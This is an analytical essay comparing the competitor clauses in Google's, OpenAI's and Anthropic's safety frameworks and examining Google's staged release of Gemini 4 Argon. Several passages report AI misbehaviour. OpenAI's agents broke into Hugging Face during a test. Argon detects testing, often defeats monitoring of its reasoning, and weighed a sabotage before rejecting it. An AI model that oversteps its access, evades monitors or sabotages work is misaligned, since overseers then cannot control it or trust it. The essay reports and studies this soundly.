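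The second reading explains more of the rewrite when it comes to the strength of safeguards, which now depends on competitors more directly than it did in version 2.0. But "relocation" leaves out a difference in who has to act first. Under the adoption condition, every developer could wait for the others, and Google could have withheld protection from the first model in the world to reach a CCL. The comparison rules give no grounds for weaker safeguards in that situation, because there is no comparable model to point to. They also give little room for weaker safeguards to a company that follows a well-protected leader. That room opens only when someone releases a capable model with weak protection, and a single developer that publishes its weights can open it for every company.

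## How OpenAI and Anthropic word the same idea

OpenAI published its own rule about competitors' safeguards on 15 April 2025, ten weeks after Google's version 2.0. Anthropic had written one before either of them. All three companies reason that a developer's precautions achieve less when a rival takes none. They differ on what must happen before they may act on that reasoning, and on what they owe the public when they do.

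### OpenAI's section on marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the counterpart of Google's framework. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model with Critical capability creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release.

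Like Google, OpenAI uses two baselines. It sets the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model still counts as dangerous after a rival has released one like it. OpenAI considers rivals later, when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", covers the case where another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised. OpenAI writes that such a system could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. This is milder than Google's effectiveness claim because OpenAI's safeguards lose only part of their effect, and only after another developer has produced such a system. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it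 requires in that area.

Under section 4.3, the trigger is met if the other company were to "develop or release" the system, but the launch post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the framework's change log both require release. The release-only wording fits the argument better, because outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, and OpenAI would struggle to confirm anything about it.

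### Four limits

The first of four limits is that OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, though it doesn't say what would count as rigorous. It would have to establish that the rival's system is capable enough to meet the threshold and that its safeguards are poor. Capability is hard to confirm from outside. OpenAI tests its own models using versions that almost never refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do, but it can't get such a version of a competitor's model unless the competitor has published the weights or agrees to help. Testing the ordinary product could therefore underestimate the system's capability, although a product that freely gave dangerous help would establish both points.

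OpenAI must also find that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Although the wording refers to overall risk, this limits the marginal risk of weaker safeguards, because the rival's system already exists. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully" and does not say whether it would add up successive adjustments, which might each be too small to matter but matter together.

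OpenAI then has to acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. Section 4.3 sets no deadline for this. The launch post is a little stricter. In it, OpenAI writes that it would "first" confirm the change, acknowledge the adjustment and assess the risk, which suggests that the announcement comes before the safeguards change.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. In the framework, but not in the launch post, OpenAI also promises to share information that validates the claim. The framework doesn't specify who would receive the information or how to rank two sets of safeguards when one company has better monitoring and the other has better refusals.

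The last limit makes a difference in the earlier example, where 20 of 100 criminal groups could misuse model N and 90 could already misuse its rival R. A company under OpenAI's rule could probably release N too, since N is better protected than R and adds little danger. But it would have to tell the public that it had lowered its requirements, and show that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's.

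Now suppose the company weakens N's safeguards until 90 groups can defeat them, 87 of which can already misuse R. N then gives the capability to three new groups, which is within the reviewers' limit of five. Google's summary of its criteria could allow this release, because R is similarly capable and has few safeguards. OpenAI's rule would forbid it, because N would be no better protected than R.

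If 89 groups could defeat N's safeguards, though, N would be "more protective" than R by a single group, and that might satisfy OpenAI's wording. Requiring a developer to be more protective than a rival guarantees little when the rival is very careless. If anyone can download the rival model's weights, almost any security is an improvement. In such cases the public has to rely on the limit on overall risk, which is the vaguest of the four.

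OpenAI also doesn't say what happens if the rival later repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model. Section 4.3 doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old level, even though the reason for lowering it would be gone. Google's framework has the same gap.

### A second route, without an announcement

Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, under much lighter conditions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a particular deployment "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To assess that baseline, it reviews models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

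OpenAI's wording closely resembles Google's deployment test. A rival's model is one consideration among several, with no stated weight. OpenAI does not have to announce that it has considered the rival's model, and it does not have to stay more protective than the rival.

Under section 4.3 OpenAI changes the standard for a whole capability area, and under section 4.2 it applies the standard to one deployment. That standard requires only that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the committee may count a dangerous baseline when it decides whether they do. It could approve a weakly protected model on that ground without ever concluding that it had adjusted the standard, in which case the four limits would not apply.

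For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any decisive context, so outsiders might learn that a rival's model had determined the decision. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise the account to protect safety or intellectual property. This promise is weaker than the one in section 4.3, which makes acknowledgement a condition of the adjustment itself.

### Google's rules and OpenAI's compared

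The table sets the two comparison rules in Google's version 3.1 beside section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework.

| | Google: deployment safeguards | Google: security | OpenAI: section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Other models have similar capabilities or risk profiles | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
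| Safeguards covered | Those against misuse of a released model | Protection of the weights | Those that OpenAI requires in the capability area concerned |
| Who decides | An internal "governance function" | Google, by its own assessment | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| Evidence required | A safety case, with no set standard of proof about rivals | None specified | Rigorous confirmation of the facts, and a finding that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
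| Public notice | None required | None required | An acknowledgement, and information to show that OpenAI is still more protective |
| Minimum level kept | None in the summary of criteria; in a separate example, Google's safeguards are the stronger ones | The level of the comparable models | A level above the other developer's |

The companies differ most on security. Google can match a rival's level without telling anyone, while OpenAI has to exceed the rival's level and announce the adjustment. The difference between matching and exceeding may be small in practice, for the reason the 89 groups illustrate. The announcement matters more because it lets journalists, regulators and the rival dispute the facts.

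OpenAI's rule is also broader in the areas it covers. Google left competitors' deployment safeguards off its list for models that speed up AI research, but section 4.3 applies to all three of OpenAI's areas, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI's required safeguards include some against models that act against their users' wishes. The limit on overall risk ought to prevent an adjustment there, because a badly supervised model at another laboratory does not reduce the harm that OpenAI's own model could do, but OpenAI leaves that to the judgement of whoever applies the rule.

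The two companies' decision procedures are similar, and neither gives an outsider a vote. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects the remaining risk, appoints the group's members, and can decide without the group. But OpenAI identifies who is responsible more precisely than Google does.

OpenAI's section looks firmer than the adoption condition in Google's version 2.0, which depended on whether others adopted similar protocols. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place by default until a specific rival takes a specific action, so OpenAI has to keep them if it knows nothing about its competitors. Its trigger is easier to meet in one way, however, because a single careless developer is enough, as under Google's later comparison rules.

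### What readers made of it in 2025

Fortune (2025) reported the day after publication that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The article contrasted this with the company's earlier position that it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

The report was right that section 4.3 covers Critical models, but the section requires more than a similar model from a rival. The rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet its four limits. A further obstacle in April 2025 was that OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need and told itself to "halt further development" until it had. That instruction is in the framework's list of safeguards for each threshold, so one could argue that section 4.3 allows OpenAI to relax the halt as well, and nothing in the text rules this out.

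The specialist review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the section good and was more favourable to it than to most of the document. It singled out the promise to stay more protective than the other developer. The reviewer did not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but thought that a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than the alternative. He also thought the clause might help by making it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were.

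A company with no legitimate way to lower a safeguard may lower it quietly, or redefine the threshold so that the safeguard never applies. A clause with a public procedure gives the company a more honest option, as long as following the procedure would embarrass it less than being caught doing either.

The same reviewer's more damaging criticism of the framework as a whole was that OpenAI says safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, but not how sure it must be that they do. He concluded that the framework was too weak to constrain the company anyway. If he is right, the conditions on lowering the standard matter less than they appear to, because outsiders cannot easily tell when a standard this loose has been lowered. He also noted that OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations in its first framework and then ignored the commitment, which is a reason for caution about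 any promise to share information.

### The clause since then

OpenAI does not seem to have invoked section 4.3. An adjustment under that section would require a public acknowledgement, and I found none in OpenAI's main safety announcements of 2026. This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI has not used section 4.3, but it is almost no evidence about section 4.2, under which OpenAI could have counted a rival's model in its favour without announcing it.

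In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California's law requires and which also summarises how the company follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, if a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until additional measures have reduced the risk sufficiently. The framework has no competitor clause that would make allowance for what other companies have released.

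OpenAI kept the competitor clause in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and left it out of the legal document that it wrote to satisfy regulators. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the legal document says that OpenAI will continue to use it. An adjustment under section 4.3 of the framework would not release OpenAI from the legal document, which also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

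The legal document also partly closes the gap about rivals that change course. OpenAI commits in it to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. If one of the reasons was a competitor's weak safeguards, an improvement in those safeguards would be such a condition. But OpenAI still decides what counts as "acceptable" here too, and the missing clause does not prove that its staff ignore competitors when they decide.

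In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. In August OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and that it would develop the framework accordingly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI believed the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging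 Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

In those weeks, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from the one section 4.3 allows. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its more capable models, which it estimated would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. In the announcement, it neither made these steps depend on competitors taking them too nor mentioned the competitor clause.

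OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own agents and to a model that might be dangerous inside its own systems. A rival's poor safeguards would not have reduced either danger, so OpenAI could hardly have used the argument behind section 4.3. The episode shows that OpenAI will make a large sacrifice alone when its own model is the problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if a competitor released an equally capable model with fewer restrictions and began to take its customers.

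OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI still used the same levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. None of the posts from 7 October to 9 November at the top of OpenAI's *Safety* news page announces a new version.

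OpenAI's practice has moved beyond the 2025 text. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back until it could meet its safety standards. The promised rewrite was therefore under way in practice, but the April 2025 document, including its competitor clause, was very probably still the published rule. It is unclear whether the clause will survive the rewrite. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders have since argued for common standards that would keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage. Such clauses arise from worry about that disadvantage.

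### Anthropic: an emergency, a careless rival, and the end of the lone pause

In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them in time. Neither Google nor OpenAI made this promise in the same form.

Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent that catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

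Anthropic's reasoning there differs from Google's and OpenAI's. Anthropic wanted to be free to build a defence against a rival, which assumes that its own work could make a large difference. It was not claiming that its safeguards would be useless because the rival had none. An ordinary competitor with a careless product would not have met the condition.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy and added a footnote about competitors that did rest on marginal risk. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because the risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the United States government to regulate.

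Anthropic published this clause about six months before OpenAI's section 4.3. A rival's conduct triggers both, and both require a public statement. Anthropic's clause was looser in two ways. It let the company act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross the threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already acted, and it did not commit Anthropic to remaining more protective than the rival. But Anthropic also undertook to say how dangerous the situation had become and to seek a remedy from government, while OpenAI has to admit only that it is making an adjustment. A company that lowers its safeguards because the world is already dangerous has a reason to tell people so, and of the three companies, only Anthropic's rule required this.

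Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone if its safeguards were not ready, instead of adding another exception to it. Anthropic argues in the introduction that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the field's pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

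Anthropic's claim is stronger than Google's claim about effectiveness, because Anthropic holds that a pause by one company could do harm, not just too little good. That conclusion follows only if Anthropic's presence at the front of the field reduces the danger from AI by more than its own models add to it, and a company that makes money from being there is poorly placed to judge that impartially. The argument is also about pauses, so it doesn't show that safeguards are pointless unless other companies adopt them too.

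The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Google had made a similar but vaguer distinction in version 2.0. Anthropic's is more useful to an outsider because it shows which measures belong to each group.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with TIME. He said that stopping model training would not have helped anyone, and that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he welcomed the greater openness about risks. But he worried that without fixed thresholds that force a halt, the danger could grow in small steps, none of which would set off an alarm.

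Painter's objection applies less to OpenAI's section 4.3, where a public acknowledgement would show when the standard fell. Google's comparison rules include nothing that would show this. Anthropic has replaced a promise to pause, which anyone could have checked, with published plans and risk reports that take expertise to assess.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take other developers into account at an earlier stage, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome; Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models; and Amazon compared a model's help with weapons to that of other publicly available research and tools.

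## What Google did with Gemini 4 Argon

Google's comparison rules matter only when a model comes close enough to a CCL to need strong safeguards. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, came that close. Google added safeguards and gave the model to vetted cyber defenders for about two weeks before opening it to paying customers. It is much harder to establish whether competitors' models influenced those decisions.

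### Close to two CCLs

In a passage that thezvi quotes from the summary of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the CCL for cyber attacks, the CCL for weapons (for biological information), and the lower Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

"Unmitigated" means the model without its safeguards. "Approaching" a CCL is not the same as reaching it, so Google's wording leaves open whether Argon needed a safety case and the recommended level of security. thezvi's paraphrase, that Argon's capabilities are "potentially crossing key thresholds", goes further than Google's wording.

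| Capability level | Google's finding for Argon |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons (CCL) | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it |
| Cyber attacks (CCL) | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it |
| Harmful manipulation (CCL) | Not among the three thresholds in the quoted passage |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Tracked Capability Level) | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it |
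| Speeding up or automating AI research (CCLs) | In a separate, broader assessment: no significant end-to-end acceleration; some components becoming automated, with humans still involved |

The framework recommends "2+" security for the weapons and cyber CCLs, but it lets Google settle for the level that comparable models have, so Google may have applied a different level to Argon. The report's chapter on mitigations has headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of the model's own behaviour, and trusted access, but none for protecting the weights from theft. Google may cover the subject under another heading or keep the details confidential.

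### Safeguards in layers

To prevent misuse, Google filters the training data and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. While people use Argon, Google runs automated classifiers on requests and answers, probes that check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, and monitors that check its written reasoning. After launch, Google looks for patterns of deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts involved. thezvi considered most of this standard practice and regretted that Google kept the details vague to protect trade secrets.

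The report has a chapter on how well these safeguards work. Judging by its headings, Google tested how much dangerous material they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, separately for cyber attacks and weapons. Outside testers also examined Argon in both areas. Google therefore did much of the work a safety case requires, whether or not it considered one mandatory.

Argon's possible stealth called for a different kind of protection because the danger comes from the model itself. Google built a platform that monitors Argon's reasoning and actions when it works as an agent and alerts a dedicated response team. thezvi reports two weaknesses. Argon recognises that it is being tested more often than earlier models did, and it can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. He also quotes a passage in which Argon rejected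 a sabotage because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason gives little reassurance about how Argon would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

In the same part of the report, Google "strongly" encourages the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning readable. Google already does this by not training Argon directly against its monitors, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions. It does not make this practice conditional on other developers adopting it. The practice also costs far less than SL4 security, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards that Google worried about in February 2025.

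### The grounds for release

Google says it considers Argon safe because of its own work. In the summary, it writes that it has implemented mitigations in response to the new capabilities "to ensure our model remains safe to use". In the shorter model card, it adds that adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase thezvi did not find comforting.

Neither the passages that thezvi quotes from the summary nor the headings of the misuse chapters mention competitors' models or safeguards as a reason for accepting the risk. This is only weak evidence that Google made no such comparison, because the argument could fit in one sentence in the conclusion of either misuse assessment, and the framework also allows Google's reviewers to count rivals' models as part of the baseline without naming them. Whether Google used its comparison rules for Argon is therefore unproven.

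### Thirteen days with the defenders

Google first released Argon through its Fairwind Program, which gives trusted cyber defenders early access. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Google wanted them to use the model's full ability to find, confirm and repair software flaws.

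The first outsiders to use Argon could therefore have fewer safeguards on their version than the public got later. This can still be consistent with the framework, which lets Google consider how widely it offers a model. Google vetted these users instead of refusing their requests. It could justify this stage by who the defenders were, without pointing to a rival's careless release. That justification weakens as the group grows, because each partner has staff and accounts that an attacker could try to exploit. By November, Google was working with 650 Fairwind partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

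Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google named four areas to strengthen before a wider release: defences against misuse, defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the sealed environments where agents run. Google was also taking part in the United States government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggested that Google wanted to avoid a standoff with the government like the one over Anthropic's Mythos models. If so, Google had a reason for caution unrelated to its framework.

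Google released Argon more widely on 13 October. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra and Pro plans got it in the Gemini app, and developers got it through Google's programming tools, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, also reported that it was available on the paid plan and in the Gemini API, which other companies use to build on the model. Google published a safety post that day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and updated the model card.

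Google had strengthened its protections against misuse for this release. Punto Informatico describes three layers against jailbreaks, which seem to be the classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors of the safety report. The reasoning monitors can end a conversation. In Google's internal tests, Argon refused to write code to exploit software flaws or to help with biological weapons, and Google blocked more weapons-related requests than it had with earlier models. Argon followed hidden instructions in 0.7 per cent of prompt-injection tests. The article gives no comparable figure from before the two weeks, so it is hard to tell how much the defenders' feedback improved the safeguards.

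Google repeated the procedure with Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. When Google announced Carbon on 28 October, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that it would roll out gradually "as we did with Argon", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. Trusted defenders again got access first. Google built Carbon's safeguards on Argon's and planned to refine them with the defenders' feedback, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google released Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers and paying API customers on 10 November. Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026) reports that Google kept a cyber version with fewer guardrails within Fairwind.

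For both models, the wider release came thirteen days after the announcement. This could be a coincidence, or Google may have needed about the same time to respond to its testers in each case. Google may also now plan a fixed delay of about two weeks, in which case the delay's length is little evidence of how dangerous it judged either model to be. A delay this short is also easy for Google compared with the security measures it had called burdensome.

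### Did Google have a weak rival to point to?

Google could have counted a rival model in favour of Argon's public release only if that model was public, had similar capabilities and had few safeguards. The published test scores show how uncertain even the comparison of capabilities can be.

On CWE-bench, which tests how well a model repairs security flaws, Argon tied at 68 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. On a broader index of financial, coding, legal and tax work, Argon scored about 69 per cent and Grok 4.7 about 55, according to Hindustan Times. Whether Google could have called Grok an equal therefore depends on the benchmark. Neither benchmark measures how much a model helps an attacker, which matters most for the cyber CCL.

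ExploitGym comes closer, because it tests whether a model can tell if attackers could exploit a flaw. Carbon scored 54.8 per cent and Astra 42.4, according to figures Google published at Carbon's launch. Google tested Carbon with its guardrails off, so the score reflects ability rather than willingness to help. If the gap carries over to real attacks, Google was ahead of OpenAI in this area, and a comparison rule gives a leader less justification for relaxing its guardrails. In that case, even if Astra had no guardrails, releasing Carbon without them would still have given attackers capabilities that Astra lacked.

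Such a lead may not last long. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day that Google opened Carbon to subscribers, and by Anthropic's figures, the two models lead on most benchmarks. But if Anthropic guards them well, their release gives Google no reason to relax its own safeguards.

### Earlier Gemini models

In 2025, Google had less capable models and an earlier version of its framework. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, records that Google found Gemini 2.5 Pro below the first CCLs for uplift and autonomy, and below both CCLs for instrumental reasoning, the ability a model would need to undermine human control. Google ran these tests even though version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, included the statement that Google's adoption "may depend" on others.

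By August, Google was less sure about weapons. It accepted that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning about each problem, might be close to a weapons threshold, and it offered the model to Ultra subscribers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, seven weeks before version 3.0 introduced the comparison rules, so Google could not have been applying those rules when it made that decision.

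Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the framework. Google's separate framework report for the model examined four domains of severe risk and treated misalignment as an additional "exploratory area". The Argon report gives more space to loss of control, the risk for which comparison with rivals makes least sense. It has a long chapter on the subject, with assessments against set capability levels.

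Gemini 3.1 Pro came between the two. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) presented it in February as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google calls Argon a "significant step up" from previous Gemini models in the areas the framework covers, which implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro was further from the thresholds. thezvi warns that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, seemingly choosing whichever made Argon look better. His clearest example concerns flattery of users rather than weapons or cyber attacks, but it shows how a company that selects its own baseline can make a new model look better.

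### Why the restraint proves so little

Google added filters, monitors and a restricted first stage to Argon without an industry-wide agreement, even though the model was only approaching a CCL. At least for deployment safeguards, this counts against the suspicion that Google meant to do nothing until the whole industry had matched its safeguards.

Google's staged release of Argon does not show that it would do the same if a competitor undercut it on safeguards. Anthropic had faced a similar dilemma over Mythos, and OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so Google was not the only company being careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that ignores its rivals' safeguards would stage the release of a model like Argon nine times out of ten. A company that weakens its safeguards as far as its rivals' conduct allows would still stage the release eight times out of ten when those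 rivals are careful, because their conduct allows little weakening. An observer who initially thought Google equally likely to be either kind of company should, after seeing a staged release, raise the probability that it is the first kind only from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

If an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards had already been on sale, the second company might have staged its release only two times in ten. The same restraint would then raise the figure to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. Restraint is informative when a company has an excuse to drop it, and Google may not have had a good excuse in the autumn of 2026.

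Even with such an excuse available, outsiders would depend on Google to reveal how it reached its decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against their overseers. They found new concerns that affected the argument's scope. They also could not tell whether Google had used the argument to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. If specialists cannot tell whether a published safety case affected a decision, they are unlikely to detect an unpublished remark about a competitor.

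Google now publishes far more than it did in 2025, when Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager" and "worrisome". The Argon report is a large improvement on that card. But a Google spokesperson also told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic objected that specialised versions, including those for cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the model they come from. This objection applies to Carbon, which is in the same family as Argon, performs better on cyber tests and has a version with fewer guardrails. On 23 November, nearly two weeks after Google put Carbon on general sale, Google DeepMind's official list, *Model cards*, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. Google may have published its assessment elsewhere. If not, there is even less public information about whether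 rivals' models counted in Carbon's favour than there is for Argon.

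## Could the condition be met? Common standards, laws and accords

Google says some of its safeguards protect society effectively only if "all relevant organizations" provide "similar levels of protection". It has never explained how anyone would know that this condition had been met. On a reasonable reading, the large American developers have come fairly close to meeting it on paper for biological weapons and cyber attacks, although outsiders can't verify how well each company protects its models. Developers that publish their models' weights are much further from meeting it.

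### Who has to take part

Google's wording suggests that the relevant organisations are those whose models reach critical capabilities. If so, the group differs for each capability and grows over time. Six companies might have models that help with severe cyber attacks while only one has a model that can automate AI research. That company would be "all relevant organizations" for automated AI research and could meet the condition alone until another company's model reached the same capability.

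The European Union's AI Act draws a more definite line. It puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to limit the duties to the frontier. Fifteen companies could plausibly agree on a level of protection, but Google's "all" would be close to impossible to satisfy if hundreds of models were covered.

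The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and listed safety frameworks for only five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are Chinese developers that publish the weights of many of their models. A developer without a framework may still protect its models, but it has given outsiders no thresholds or safeguards to compare with Google's.

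### Published weights, and the time before they catch up

A developer that publishes its models' weights gives up most of its safeguards, but it could still meet Google's condition by withholding the weights of its most dangerous models. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an imaginary company would withhold the weights of models that could guide non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons. The company would also filter dangerous biology and chemistry out of the training data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on controlling who has the weights.

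Google's framework also lets it publish the weights of a model at a CCL if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Such a release by Google could itself prevent the condition from being met for everyone else.

As long as closed models are ahead, though, safeguards on them can delay the spread of a capability that they can't hold back for good. In the earlier invented example, a capable model with thin safeguards raised the yearly chance of a severe biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Suppose instead that Google is first to build such a model and guards it perfectly, and that somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one nine months later. Google's safeguards have then avoided an added risk of

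4 in 1,000 × 9/12 = 3 in 1,000.

With a three-month lag, they would have avoided only 1 in 1,000. The gain could be larger if governments and companies used the delay to prepare. If better screening of DNA orders meant the open model raised the yearly chance to only 3 in 1,000, the delay would keep that chance 2 in 1,000 lower every year.

The relevant lag is in the dangerous skill itself. An open model might be a year behind on general tests but much less behind at finding software flaws. The general figure would then make Google's safeguards against cyber attacks look more durable than they are.

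The lag also means that Google's condition could be met for a time and then stop being met. While only closed models have a capability, the relevant organisations might be a handful of companies that all guard their models well, so the condition could be met for those months. It would no longer be met once someone published comparable weights. A developer that assumed the answer never changes would miss the period in which its safeguards do the most good.

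### Seoul and Sacramento: similar documents

Companies beyond the largest American developers also joined the pledge made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty companies had joined by December 2025, but at least eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve published frameworks cover many of the same topics. All twelve include deployment safeguards and eleven include protection of model weights, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

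The levels of protection differ more than the chapter headings do. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic wanted to protect its more dangerous models against organised cybercriminals, corporate spies, its own employees and some untargeted state hacking. Microsoft wanted to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Google recommended only SL2 for weapons and cyber attacks, but it later moved to "2+", which is closer to the other two.

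The leading companies converged on adding safeguards against biological weapons without a treaty or a shared numerical threshold. METR noted that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided that one of their models might have reached the company's own threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and each had added safeguards. Under the adoption condition in version 2.0, then in force, this would have been decent evidence that others were adopting similar protocols.

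The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, works on shared methods. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google cites the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed it. These reports can help companies run comparable tests, but companies don't have to follow them.

California's Senate Bill 53 is legally binding, but it holds each company to its own published rules. If Google's rules let it match a rival's weak security, Google can do so without breaking the law. The law makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it doesn't require those promises to be similar.

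### The EU Code: a minimum for security

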